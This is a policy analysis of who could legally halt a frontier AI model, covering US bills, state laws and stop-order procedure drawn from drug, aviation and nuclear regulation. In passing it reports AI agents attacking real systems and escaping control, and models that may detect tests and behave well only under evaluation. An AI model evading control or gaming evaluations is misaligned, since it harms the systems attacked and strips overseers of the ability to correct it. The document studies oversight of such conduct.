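### What Britain can't order

Britain's AISI is one of the strongest government testing teams, but no law lets it demand access to a model or block a release, so it relies on developers' agreement. After Mythos 5 attacked real systems in July, AISI could pause its own evaluations and publish its findings, but it could not have ordered Anthropic to stop using the model.

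Other British authorities have narrower powers. Ministers can block some takeovers and technology transfers on national security grounds, and the data protection regulator can order a company to stop misusing personal data. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services covered by the Online Safety Act and ask a court to restrict access to them. None of these laws sets a standard for whether a frontier model is safe enough to train, use or release.

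The table compares these authorities' powers over frontier models as of early December 2026.

| Authority | Trigger | Stage reached | Strongest measure | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Inadequate information, a breach of the AI Act or systemic risk | Models on the EU market; power over training and internal use is in dispute | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines of up to 3% of turnover | Requests for information |
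| California's attorney general | A breach of SB 53, including of the developer's own framework | Release and internal use, through disclosure duties | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| New York's attorney general and financial services department | A breach of the RAISE Act | Mainly release and internal use, through disclosure duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
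| Illinois's attorney general | A breach of SB 315's disclosure or audit duties | Mainly release, through disclosure and audits | Civil penalties | No known penalty |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | A plan to offer a generative AI service to the public | Before and after public release | Refusal to accept a filing, or suspension of the service | 302 services accepted by the end of 2024 |
| AISI in Britain | The developer's agreement to testing | Before and after release | None; it can only advise and publish | Tests of frontier models, but no orders |

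## Who would hold the power to stop under the bills before Congress?

When Lutnick took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, he had to use export controls because Congress had never given an official the power to stop a frontier model on safety grounds. Several bills and drafts from the second half of 2026 would create that power. Most would give it to the Commerce Department and one to the Department of Homeland Security, and a draft Anthropic has circulated would leave the decision to a federal judge. They also differ in what an official must show before stopping a model, which determines whether a model could be stopped only because the evidence that it is safe is weak.

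### Where the bills stand

None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Trahan published a revised version in November. Obernolte is still discussing it with her but has not formally joined it, according to Hashim and colleagues.

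Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with members of both parties on the same day as the original FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which three House members released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. One of them, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican, which makes the draft the only one of the three leading bills with backing from both parties.

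Senators have been negotiating separately. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a bill might appear within days. A month later, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, still seemed far from a deal on the bill they were reportedly working on.

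Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will take control in January, but to enact a bill they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. In September Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A narrow emergency power may be more likely to pass than licensing. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

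### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the July bill, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

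The Secretary could make an order much narrower than Lutnick's letter in June. It could apply only to certain people or purposes, or only while particular safeguards were missing. For example, an order could let customers keep using a model but require the developer to stop using it for AI research. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs or weights. Without this rule, a developer could get around an order by making a near-copy.

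The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment, for up to 45 days. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Together, the two orders could keep a model offline for up to 135 days, more than seven times as long as the controls on Fable 5 lasted. Each renewal can add up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

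Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that defied the Secretary for all 135 days could owe $1.35 billion. The largest developers might be able to afford that, but an executive who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. A request like the one the White House made to OpenAI in June might count as such an attempt if officials made it because of that kind of risk. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic probably wouldn't, because the reason he gave was that foreign military intelligence users might get hold of the models. An official without enough evidence for an emergency order could therefore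 still use export controls and give a different reason.

If Congress also passed Lieu's Kill Switch Act, the same clause could prevent Homeland Security from using its new power under that Act in the emergencies that matter most. Under the clause, no other law authorises this kind of restriction unless that law expressly refers to section 8, so the Kill Switch Act would need such a reference.

### What counts as catastrophic?

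In the July text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
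- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule leaves out harm that accumulates across incidents. Suppose criminals use a model for 1,000 separate attacks that each cause $2 million in damage. The total is $2 billion, but no single attack comes close to the threshold, so the Commerce Department would have to argue that they were one incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage either.

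The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because this definition requires the risk, not the disaster itself, to be present or impending, an official could argue that a serious danger of a disaster two years away already qualifies. The developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Both readings are plausible, and Congress could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence to the bill.

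The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report many incidents that fall well short of a catastrophe. It would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas California's SB 53 counts one only if it causes death or injury. If the Act had been in force in July and had covered the models involved, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the attack on Hugging Face once it had good reason to believe its agents were responsible. It found evidence of that on 20 July. The Secretary would then have known about the attack, but could have stopped further tests only by arguing that the next escape might be far more damaging.

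### A kill switch, a licence or a safety standard

The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes these systems as those deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Capability is easier to show than imminence because testers can measure it before anything goes wrong. But many frontier models can already find and exploit serious software flaws, so a test of capability alone could cover most of the industry. The reach of the power would therefore depend heavily on how officials defined an emergency.

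Homeland Security helps protect power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, so it might notice damage from a dangerous model quickly. But the government's model testers work at CAISI, in the Commerce Department, so Homeland Security would have to borrow their expertise or build its own.

The three leading bills would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. A developer with poor evidence of safety would have trouble getting approval under the licensing system in Schiff's MONITOR Act, even if nobody had found a danger. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

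The SAFE AI Act draft does contain such standards, alongside government testing and the Commerce Secretary's power to block a release. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The other bills mostly deal with one model at a time, so they largely miss a danger this draft would address, which is that each model may look acceptable but the next arrives before anyone has understood the last.

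The sponsors promise civil penalties and an emergency power for cases of "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people or companies. Under that rule, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI even if no official had intervened.

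The draft's biggest weakness is that most of its rules would not take effect for 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, companies would not have to follow most of the rules until September 2028.

The Senate negotiators' draft takes a more traditional approach, putting AI companies under a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care generally means taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It could help when safety evidence is weak, because releasing a model after tests that nobody had validated might well be unreasonable. But courts often decide what is reasonable after the harm has occurred, and developers would have to guess until judges had decided some cases.

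### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic was the target of the June order and would have to obey any law Congress passes. Its discussion draft, which Politico published on 16 October after a leak, therefore warrants the same scrutiny as the other proposals and some extra suspicion.

Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for a stop order rather than issue one itself. It would have to make a detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings, that the model posed a risk. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, cites Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider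 the harm from leaving the model in use.

There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. In June, Lutnick gave Anthropic no written account of the jailbreak, and a judge would have insisted on one. An administration would also find it harder to use a safety law to take revenge on a company. Federal judges can rule on urgent requests within days, so delay is a smaller problem than it might seem.

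Uncertain evidence is a much bigger problem. A judge might have to decide whether a model behaved well in a test because it was safe or because it had detected the test, and AISI and Anthropic have disagreed on that question. When neither side can prove its point, the side with the burden of proof usually loses, and under this draft that would be the government.

The evaluators would be weaker too. They could certify themselves without holding a licence or meeting any official standard, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic may want a judge involved because it fears another arbitrary order, but that fear is a poor reason for letting evaluators certify themselves.

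Hashim thinks the draft improves on the July FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good rules on company security and provisions for containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's language on state law was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

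### An untested model in internal use

Suppose a very large developer has been using a new model internally for two months to write code and run experiments, and nothing has gone wrong. An outside checker asks how often the company's sabotage tests catch a model known to be dangerous. The company doesn't know, so its tests may be excellent or nearly worthless.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier could report the problem, because its assessment has to cover internal use. The developer would then have to say what it planned to do about it. But the Commerce Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order without finding an imminent catastrophic risk and writing down the supporting facts. Even on the looser reading of "imminent", the Secretary would need some evidence of a material risk, and in this example there is none.

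The July text offers a slower route through the courts. Large developers must follow their own safety frameworks. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for those frameworks, which could include measuring how well the developer's tests work. If this company hadn't done so, the US Attorney General could seek up to $1 million a day and ask a judge to order compliance. The judge might only order the company to do the missing work, and it could keep using the model in the meantime.

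The revised version would probably lead to a similar result, because it sets no binding federal standard that the developer could have broken. Homeland Security would struggle to treat two months without incident as an emergency. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to explain its tests when it asked for approval to release the model, but it could delay that request and keep using the model to build the next one.

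The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to solving this problem. Once its main provisions applied, government evaluators would test a model before anyone used it internally, and a federal standard could require proof that the developer's own tests worked. Outside an emergency, though, the Secretary's power to block a model applies to releases, so a developer that used a substandard model internally might face penalties rather than an immediate stop. During the first 18 months, officials would have only the emergency power.

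| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds for a stop | Could they stop this model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | No, though a court might enforce the developer's framework |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce Department | A dangerous model | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An emergency and a system capable of catastrophic harm | Probably not |
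| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No approval for release | Only if the developer wants to release it |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary, with CAISI | Serious and immediate danger, or an unacceptably dangerous release | Perhaps, through the standards for internal use, but mostly after 18 months |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Federal government | An unsafe model | Only if "unsafe" includes badly tested |
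| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A detailed case that the model poses a risk | Almost certainly not |

Most of the proposals therefore cover evidence of danger but not missing evidence of safety. Congress could close much of this gap without a general licensing system by letting the Secretary suspend internal use for a short, fixed period when a large developer fails to produce evidence that the law specifically requires. The Secretary wouldn't have to predict a disaster, and the developer would know how to end the suspension.

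### Models below the compute threshold

The example assumed a model large enough for the law to cover. The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.

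An emergency order can apply only to a frontier model, so the Secretary would normally have no power under section 8 to stop one of these smaller models, even with strong evidence that it was dangerous. Anthropic also would not have to report losing control of such a model or publish a safety report when releasing it. The company would be a frontier developer if it had ever started training a model above the threshold, but most of its duties would apply only to models above the threshold. The bill would not cover a company that always stayed below the threshold, however much money it spent.

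The definition counts more than the first training run. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for post-training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would cover the model. But suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, has it generate training data, and uses that data to train a second model with 4 × 10^25 operations. The definition doesn't mention the computing power that went into the first model. The Secretary could reach the second model through an order against the first, but only if the developer made the second model after receiving that order.

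Better training methods will probably widen the gap. If they halved the computing power needed for the same abilities each year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train today could be matched next year by one that takes 0.8 × 10^26. The law would not cover the new model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

The sponsors evidently considered this, because the bill tells the Under Secretary to take improvements in efficiency into account when adjusting the threshold. But the Under Secretary can only raise it. Raising it would help if cheaper computing power brought harmless models under the law. To cover a dangerous model that needs less computing power, the threshold would have to be lowered, and Congress would need to pass another law to do that.

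The threshold also gives developers an easy first argument against an order, which is that their model falls below it. Anthropic says public estimates of how much computing power its models used have typically been too high. A Secretary who relied on such an estimate might order a model offline and then discover that the law didn't cover it.

Trahan's revision probably doesn't fix any of this. Hashim and colleagues mention no change to the definition of a frontier model in their comparison of the three leading bills, and if the definition still uses the 10^26 figure, the gap remains.

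The simplest fix would be to let the Under Secretary lower the threshold. The EU's threshold, 10^25, is already a tenth of the American one. But a lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, and better methods would eventually let developers build dangerous ones below it too.

Covering every general-purpose model from a developer that spends enough on AI would probably work better. The FRONTIER Act already measures developers' spending, and Ball and Ramakrishnan have argued for regulating large developers as companies. Broader coverage would include models like Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, which reproduced the demonstration that caused problems for Fable 5. It needn't mean more stop orders, because the Secretary would still have to find a catastrophic risk. To cover a small company's cheap but dangerous model, officials would also need the power to add individual models based on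 test results, much as the National Security Agency can under Trump's order of 2 June.

### What would happen to state law?

States couldn't easily fill the gap if Congress passed the July text. California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would probably stop the state from lowering it to bring more models under its disclosure rules.

Section 9 of the July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California could argue that its obligations aren't "new" because they have applied since January 2026, but the summary suggests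 that the sponsors meant to override them.

No state official would lose an express power to halt a model, because none of those three laws contains one. The states would lose information, although their attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. The states would also lose the ability to tighten their own rules as the technology changed. There could also be a gap, because section 9 has no delayed start, while developers would have up to a year to publish the safety frameworks that federal law required.

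States might still be able to stop a model in other ways. The July text rules out state licensing, but it preserves general laws that don't target AI developers. That could matter for Florida, which has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. It's less clear whether the text would allow a new law that let a state attorney general ask a judge to stop an unreasonably dangerous model, as California's SB 1047 would have done. Such a law doesn't fit neatly into any of the three areas, but developers would certainly challenge it.

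Like the July FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would override the three state laws, but it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim. Florida's effort could fail to the extent that it relied on catastrophic risk. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws.

Opinion in Congress has moved away from overriding state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the broader proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the override before July, which won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In September, ARI and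 its allies asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws.

Developers' main argument for an override is that they shouldn't have to follow many different sets of rules. That argument is fairly weak for reporting. California allows 15 days for most incidents and New York will allow 72 hours, so a company can meet both deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The argument is much stronger for stop orders, since several states could halt the same model and each set different conditions for restarting it. But if Congress took that power away from the states while federal officials could act only on an imminent catastrophe, nobody could stop the untested model in the example. Congress should therefore limit state stop orders only once a federal official can also act on missing evidence.

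## How should a stop order be made, challenged and lifted?

An official who stopped a frontier model because safety evidence was missing would be acting on partial information, against a company that knows more and could lose a great deal. For decades, American regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants have stopped work under similar conditions. Their rules cover when to hear the company before issuing a stop order, how much proof to require and what allows work to resume.

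### Three orders from other industries

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can put a drug trial on "clinical hold", which delays a planned trial or suspends one that has begun. One ground for a hold is that the company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risks to participants (21 CFR 312.42). In December 2018 the FDA put a partial hold on Vanda Pharmaceuticals' plan to give patients its stomach drug tradipitant for 52 weeks. Vanda first had to run a nine-month toxicity study in animals other than rodents (Mezher, 2020, *Court Sides With FDA in Vanda Clinical Hold Suit*). The FDA had seen signs of toxicity in shorter animal studies, but it didn't have to prove that the drug would harm anyone.

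A clinical hold is the closest match for a model with untested safeguards. But the FDA could name a type of study that drug regulators in many countries already used, whereas AI testers have no equally settled way to measure whether a model would sabotage research. The FDA also learns about drug trials in advance, because a company must file its plans and wait up to 30 days before starting. American officials get no such warning before a developer starts using a model internally.

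The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes. *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes* (Miller and Gillies, 2019) reports that the FAA had maintained until then that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe, and that some 40 countries had already barred them. The FAA changed its mind when wreckage and satellite data suggested the crashes might have a shared cause. The grounding lasted until November 2020.

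The 737 MAX, like a popular AI model, was already in wide use, so grounding it hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. But aircraft are easy to count and hard to hide, while a developer can copy a model's weights to another server. The FAA also had physical evidence from two crashes, whereas an AI regulator might need to act before any harm occurs.

In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down its only running reactor, although there had been no accident. On 24 March the NRC's regional office heard that operators had been sleeping in the control room. An NRC investigator interviewed staff over a weekend, and on 31 March the agency gave the plant 36 hours to shut the reactor down. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that operators had slept or been inattentive for at least five months, and that managers knew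 or should have known. The agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely.

The NRC was judging an organisation more than a machine, as an AI regulator might if a developer ignored its own monitoring alerts. But a nuclear plant has a licence that the NRC can suspend, and a reactor has a recognised safe state, cold shutdown. Nobody has defined an equivalent safe state for a company with thousands of AI agents at work. Peach Bottom was still worth restarting after two years shut, whereas a frontier model would be badly out of date after that long.

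### Opening a case

A case against a developer could begin with a verifier's referral, an incident report, a government test, a whistleblower or a missed deadline. Lawmakers could make some of these triggers stop work automatically. That would prevent officials from favouring a company, but a late report or a clerical error could shut down a product that millions of people use. A safer rule would require the authority to open a case and answer the warning in writing, and let a named official decide whether to stop anything.

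Officials should check a warning before acting on it, even if they have little time. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a 72-hour emergency review. Rasser argues that reviewers could work that fast because they would check one specific claim against results from earlier tests. In June, they could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and several rival models, as Anthropic later did. Officials should be able to confirm that evidence is missing even faster, because they can ask the developer for it and see whether it arrives.

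### Acting before or after a hearing

The NRC normally lets a company challenge an order before it takes effect, and the FDA normally gives a company 30 days to respond before the agency permanently ends its research programme. A prior hearing can catch a mistake before it harms anyone.

Both agencies can act before a hearing in an emergency. eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* lets the NRC make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful, but the NRC must state its reasons. The FDA can end a research programme at once if the danger is "immediate and substantial", and then offer a hearing on whether to reinstate it. An AI regulator would need this option too. The attack on Hugging Face peaked within five days of starting, so a hearing three weeks later would have been too late to limit the damage.

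In less urgent cases, the FDA's approach to clinical holds is a useful compromise. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, FDA staff try to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold. An AI regulator could similarly give a developer 48 hours to produce missing evidence or agree to stop.

Even such a short warning could give the developer time to copy the weights elsewhere or have the model generate training data for its successor. The notice should therefore require the developer to preserve its records, leave the weights where they are and not start training on the model's outputs.

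Courts can also block an order if the government skips notice without a good reason. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to the text published as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she found that the government had probably violated the company's right to due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond. She also faulted the Pentagon for failing to consider less intrusive measures, which Congress required it to do.

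### The written finding

A written finding should state the legal ground, the supporting facts, the activities the official wants to stop and why a milder measure wouldn't be enough. Urgency is a poor reason to omit the finding, because it can be short. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) grounded an entire type of aircraft in less than two pages of the Federal Register. It covers both crashes, the new evidence, the exceptions, the penalties and how to challenge the order in court.

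The FDA can impose a hold by telephone with a brief explanation and send the full reasons up to 30 days later. Thirty days would be too long for AI. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under the FDA's rule they could have ended before Lutnick had to give Anthropic a full explanation. A day or two is a more reasonable deadline for explaining an emergency order. In other cases, the official should finish the finding before signing the order.

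The official also needs a standard of proof. When a company challenges an NRC order that takes effect immediately, the agency's staff must show that the order rests on "adequate evidence" rather than suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. Most civil cases use a higher standard, under which a claim must be more likely true than not.

The choice matters a lot for AI because the tests are weak. In the earlier invented example, a model flagged by even the better test had only about a 30% chance of being dangerous. An official who had to show that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would lose, yet few people would board an aircraft with a 30% chance of a serious fault. For a short emergency order, adequate evidence of danger should be enough.

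An official can meet a much higher standard of proof when the ground for a stop order is missing safety evidence rather than danger. It is usually clear whether a developer ran a required test, even when it is very uncertain whether the model is dangerous. Lawmakers could therefore require strong proof that the evidence is missing without making the power to issue stop orders useless.

Another choice is how much to publish. The FAA's order appeared in the Federal Register within five days, while the FDA generally keeps clinical holds confidential, so the public often learns about them from the company. Publishing how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether an order is fair, and it may not last. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter four days after he sent it.

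Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests that officials could keep their most sensitive tests classified while publishing the criteria for choosing which models to review. Stop orders could work the same way. The authority would publish an order's grounds, scope and conditions for restarting within a few days, and give the sensitive details only to the developer, the reviewers and any judge hearing a challenge.

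### What to stop, and for how long

Because a provisional order rests on incomplete evidence, it should stop as little as possible. Rasser proposes responses that become stricter as the risk increases. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, and a moderate risk of misuse might justify narrower access and better logging. Officials would restrict a model temporarily if it had a dangerous capability and users could get past its safeguards.

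The order also needs exceptions. The FAA let airborne aircraft land, and it could permit flights without passengers for storage, repair or testing. A developer would similarly have to run a suspended model in isolation to find out what was wrong with it. Customers such as hospitals might need to be given time to switch to another model, unless continued use was itself the danger. AI agents may also need time, possibly hours, to finish or save their work.

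The FAA's grounding order had no expiry date, and neither does an FDA hold. An open-ended order protects the public if a review takes longer than expected, but it also lets officials keep a company waiting without explaining why. Rasser proposes that an order lapse if the government misses a deadline for validating the danger or writing up its determination, and the July FRONTIER Act would also limit how long each order lasts.

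If a stop order issued for missing evidence expired automatically after 45 days, the developer could refuse to run the test, wait 45 days and carry on. A better rule would end the order if the authority missed one of its deadlines, but let the authority renew it, with a new written finding, for as long as the developer had not provided the evidence.

### The hearing and the final order

The NRC gives a company 20 days to answer an order under oath and demand a hearing. If the order is already in force, the company can also ask a presiding officer to suspend its immediate effect. The company must present evidence that the order rests on suspicion or error, but the agency's staff have the burden of persuading the officer that it doesn't. The staff have five days to respond. The plant stays shut throughout, and even if the company wins, the order remains in force until the commissioners have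 considered it.

Most of this procedure would suit AI. The developer goes first because it has the records, and the government still has to justify the order. But the last step protects the agency too much. If an independent hearing officer finds that an order against a developer lacks adequate evidence, the order should end within a day or two unless a court decides otherwise.

The hearing officer shouldn't have worked on the original decision and would need technical advisers with no stake in the developer or its rivals. Customers should also be able to take part. The NRC allows other people who may be harmed by an order to request a hearing, and a similar rule would have given Legion an alternative to federal court in June.

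A final order should require stronger proof than a provisional one because both sides will have had time to test the evidence. An official who cites danger as the reason for the order should have to show that the risk is real and serious, but not that a disaster is more likely than not. The developer could instead accept the terms and skip the hearing. An NRC licensee that does so gives up its right to challenge the order later. This settles the matter, but it could let an authority pressure a desperate company into signing, so an AI regulator should publish such agreements.

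### What a court can do

A company that can't wait for a full trial can ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction. The judge considers whether the company will probably win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that no later ruling could repair, how the harms to each side compare, and the public interest. In March, Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation and won an injunction by the 26th, though Judge Lin delayed its effect for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

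The next month, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, leaving in place a separate designation that the Pentagon had issued under a different statute. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges thought Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but were reluctant to override the Pentagon on national security. They agreed to speed up the case, but Axios reported that it was still pending in late August. Even a fast-tracked lawsuit can therefore take longer than a model stays at the frontier.

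The government could also ask a judge to order a stop if officials have no power to order one themselves, or if a company has ignored their order. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for no more than 14 days. A company that disobeys the judge's order risks being held in contempt of court.

When judges review an agency's decision, they usually defer to its technical judgment but not to its view of its own legal powers. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions at the frontiers of knowledge. But in *Loper Bright* (2024), it held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute allows. A court would probably accept a careful expert finding that a developer's sabotage tests were inadequate. It would be much less willing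 to accept that an export law covers chatbot subscriptions just because the Commerce Department thinks so.

Vanda's case shows how strong this deference is. The company sued over the FDA's hold in February 2019, arguing that the agency had given no adequate scientific reason for it. The FDA asked to take the matter back and reconsider, and Vanda wanted the court to lift the hold in the meantime (Koblitz 2019, *A Doggone Shame for Vanda*). The hold stayed in place, the FDA reached the same decision with a fuller explanation, and Vanda lost in January 2020. The lawsuit had taken almost a year, longer than the nine-month animal study in dispute. The judge noted that Vanda could have given the FDA its own evidence and had not used the agency's process for resolving disputes (Koblitz 2020, *Paw Shucks*).

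Deference has limits, though. In a separate case in August 2025, an appeals court held that the FDA had wrongly denied Vanda a hearing, because the company's experts had raised a genuine factual dispute. Arnold & Porter's *Lessons From Vanda v. FDA* (2025) notes that the same court rejected the idea that the FDA must hold a hearing whenever a company asks for one. A developer should therefore get a hearing if serious outside experts support its case, but might not if it simply disagrees.

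Short orders can end before a court reviews them. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains that Legion dropped its lawsuit over the June shutdown once Anthropic restored access. The court therefore never decided whether Lutnick had the authority to issue his letter. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a published account of every order, including those that end unchallenged.

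### Should a judge approve the order first?

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before any stop, which would guard against vindictive orders but make it hard to order a stop on the grounds that evidence is missing. Judges already handle urgent search warrants at night and at weekends, so approval needn't take long.

In an emergency, however, the judge might have only a few hours to decide and hear only the government's side. A cautious judge might approve nearly everything the experts asked for, in which case the approval would add little protection.

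The FDA, the FAA and the NRC can all act without asking a judge first. Reviewing an order afterwards gives both sides time to prepare, and a mistaken order can be short. But a product launch or a customer's trust may not recover even from a short order, so the review has to be quick. A law could require a ruling within ten days of a request to suspend a provisional order.

Requiring a judge's approval beforehand makes more sense when there is no emergency and the order would be very broad, such as one that stops all of a company's training. The official then has time to wait, and a mistaken order would do a lot of damage. The judge should decide whether adequate evidence supports the stated ground, and should not have to predict what the model will do.

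### Conditions for restarting

At Peach Bottom, the NRC told the company to propose a plan for safe operation but had no established steps to follow after a shutdown. Congressional investigators at GAO identified this gap in *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, although they thought the NRC's actions were reasonable.

The company submitted its first plan in August 1987. NRC staff rejected its approach two months later because the company had not explained why it failed to find its own problems or connected its proposed changes to the causes of those problems. In the revised plan, the company traced nine problems cited in the shutdown order to four root causes and matched each cause with specific changes. According to NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), completing the accepted plan then became the essential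 condition for restarting. NRC staff inspected the work and held meetings near the plant to hear from the public.

The commissioners approved the restart in April 1989 by three votes to none, with one abstaining because he had once served on the company's board. The company had retrained the operators and replaced their high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown had cost about $250 million, and the plant would still need several months under inspectors' scrutiny to return to full power.

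The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective action on each American aircraft in Boeing's existing 737 MAX fleet before it flew again. Airlines also had to train pilots and carry out maintenance. An inspector could check each aircraft for the physical changes, but a retrained model has no replaced part to inspect. Its developer has to show that the new version behaves differently, including in situations that the testers haven't tried.

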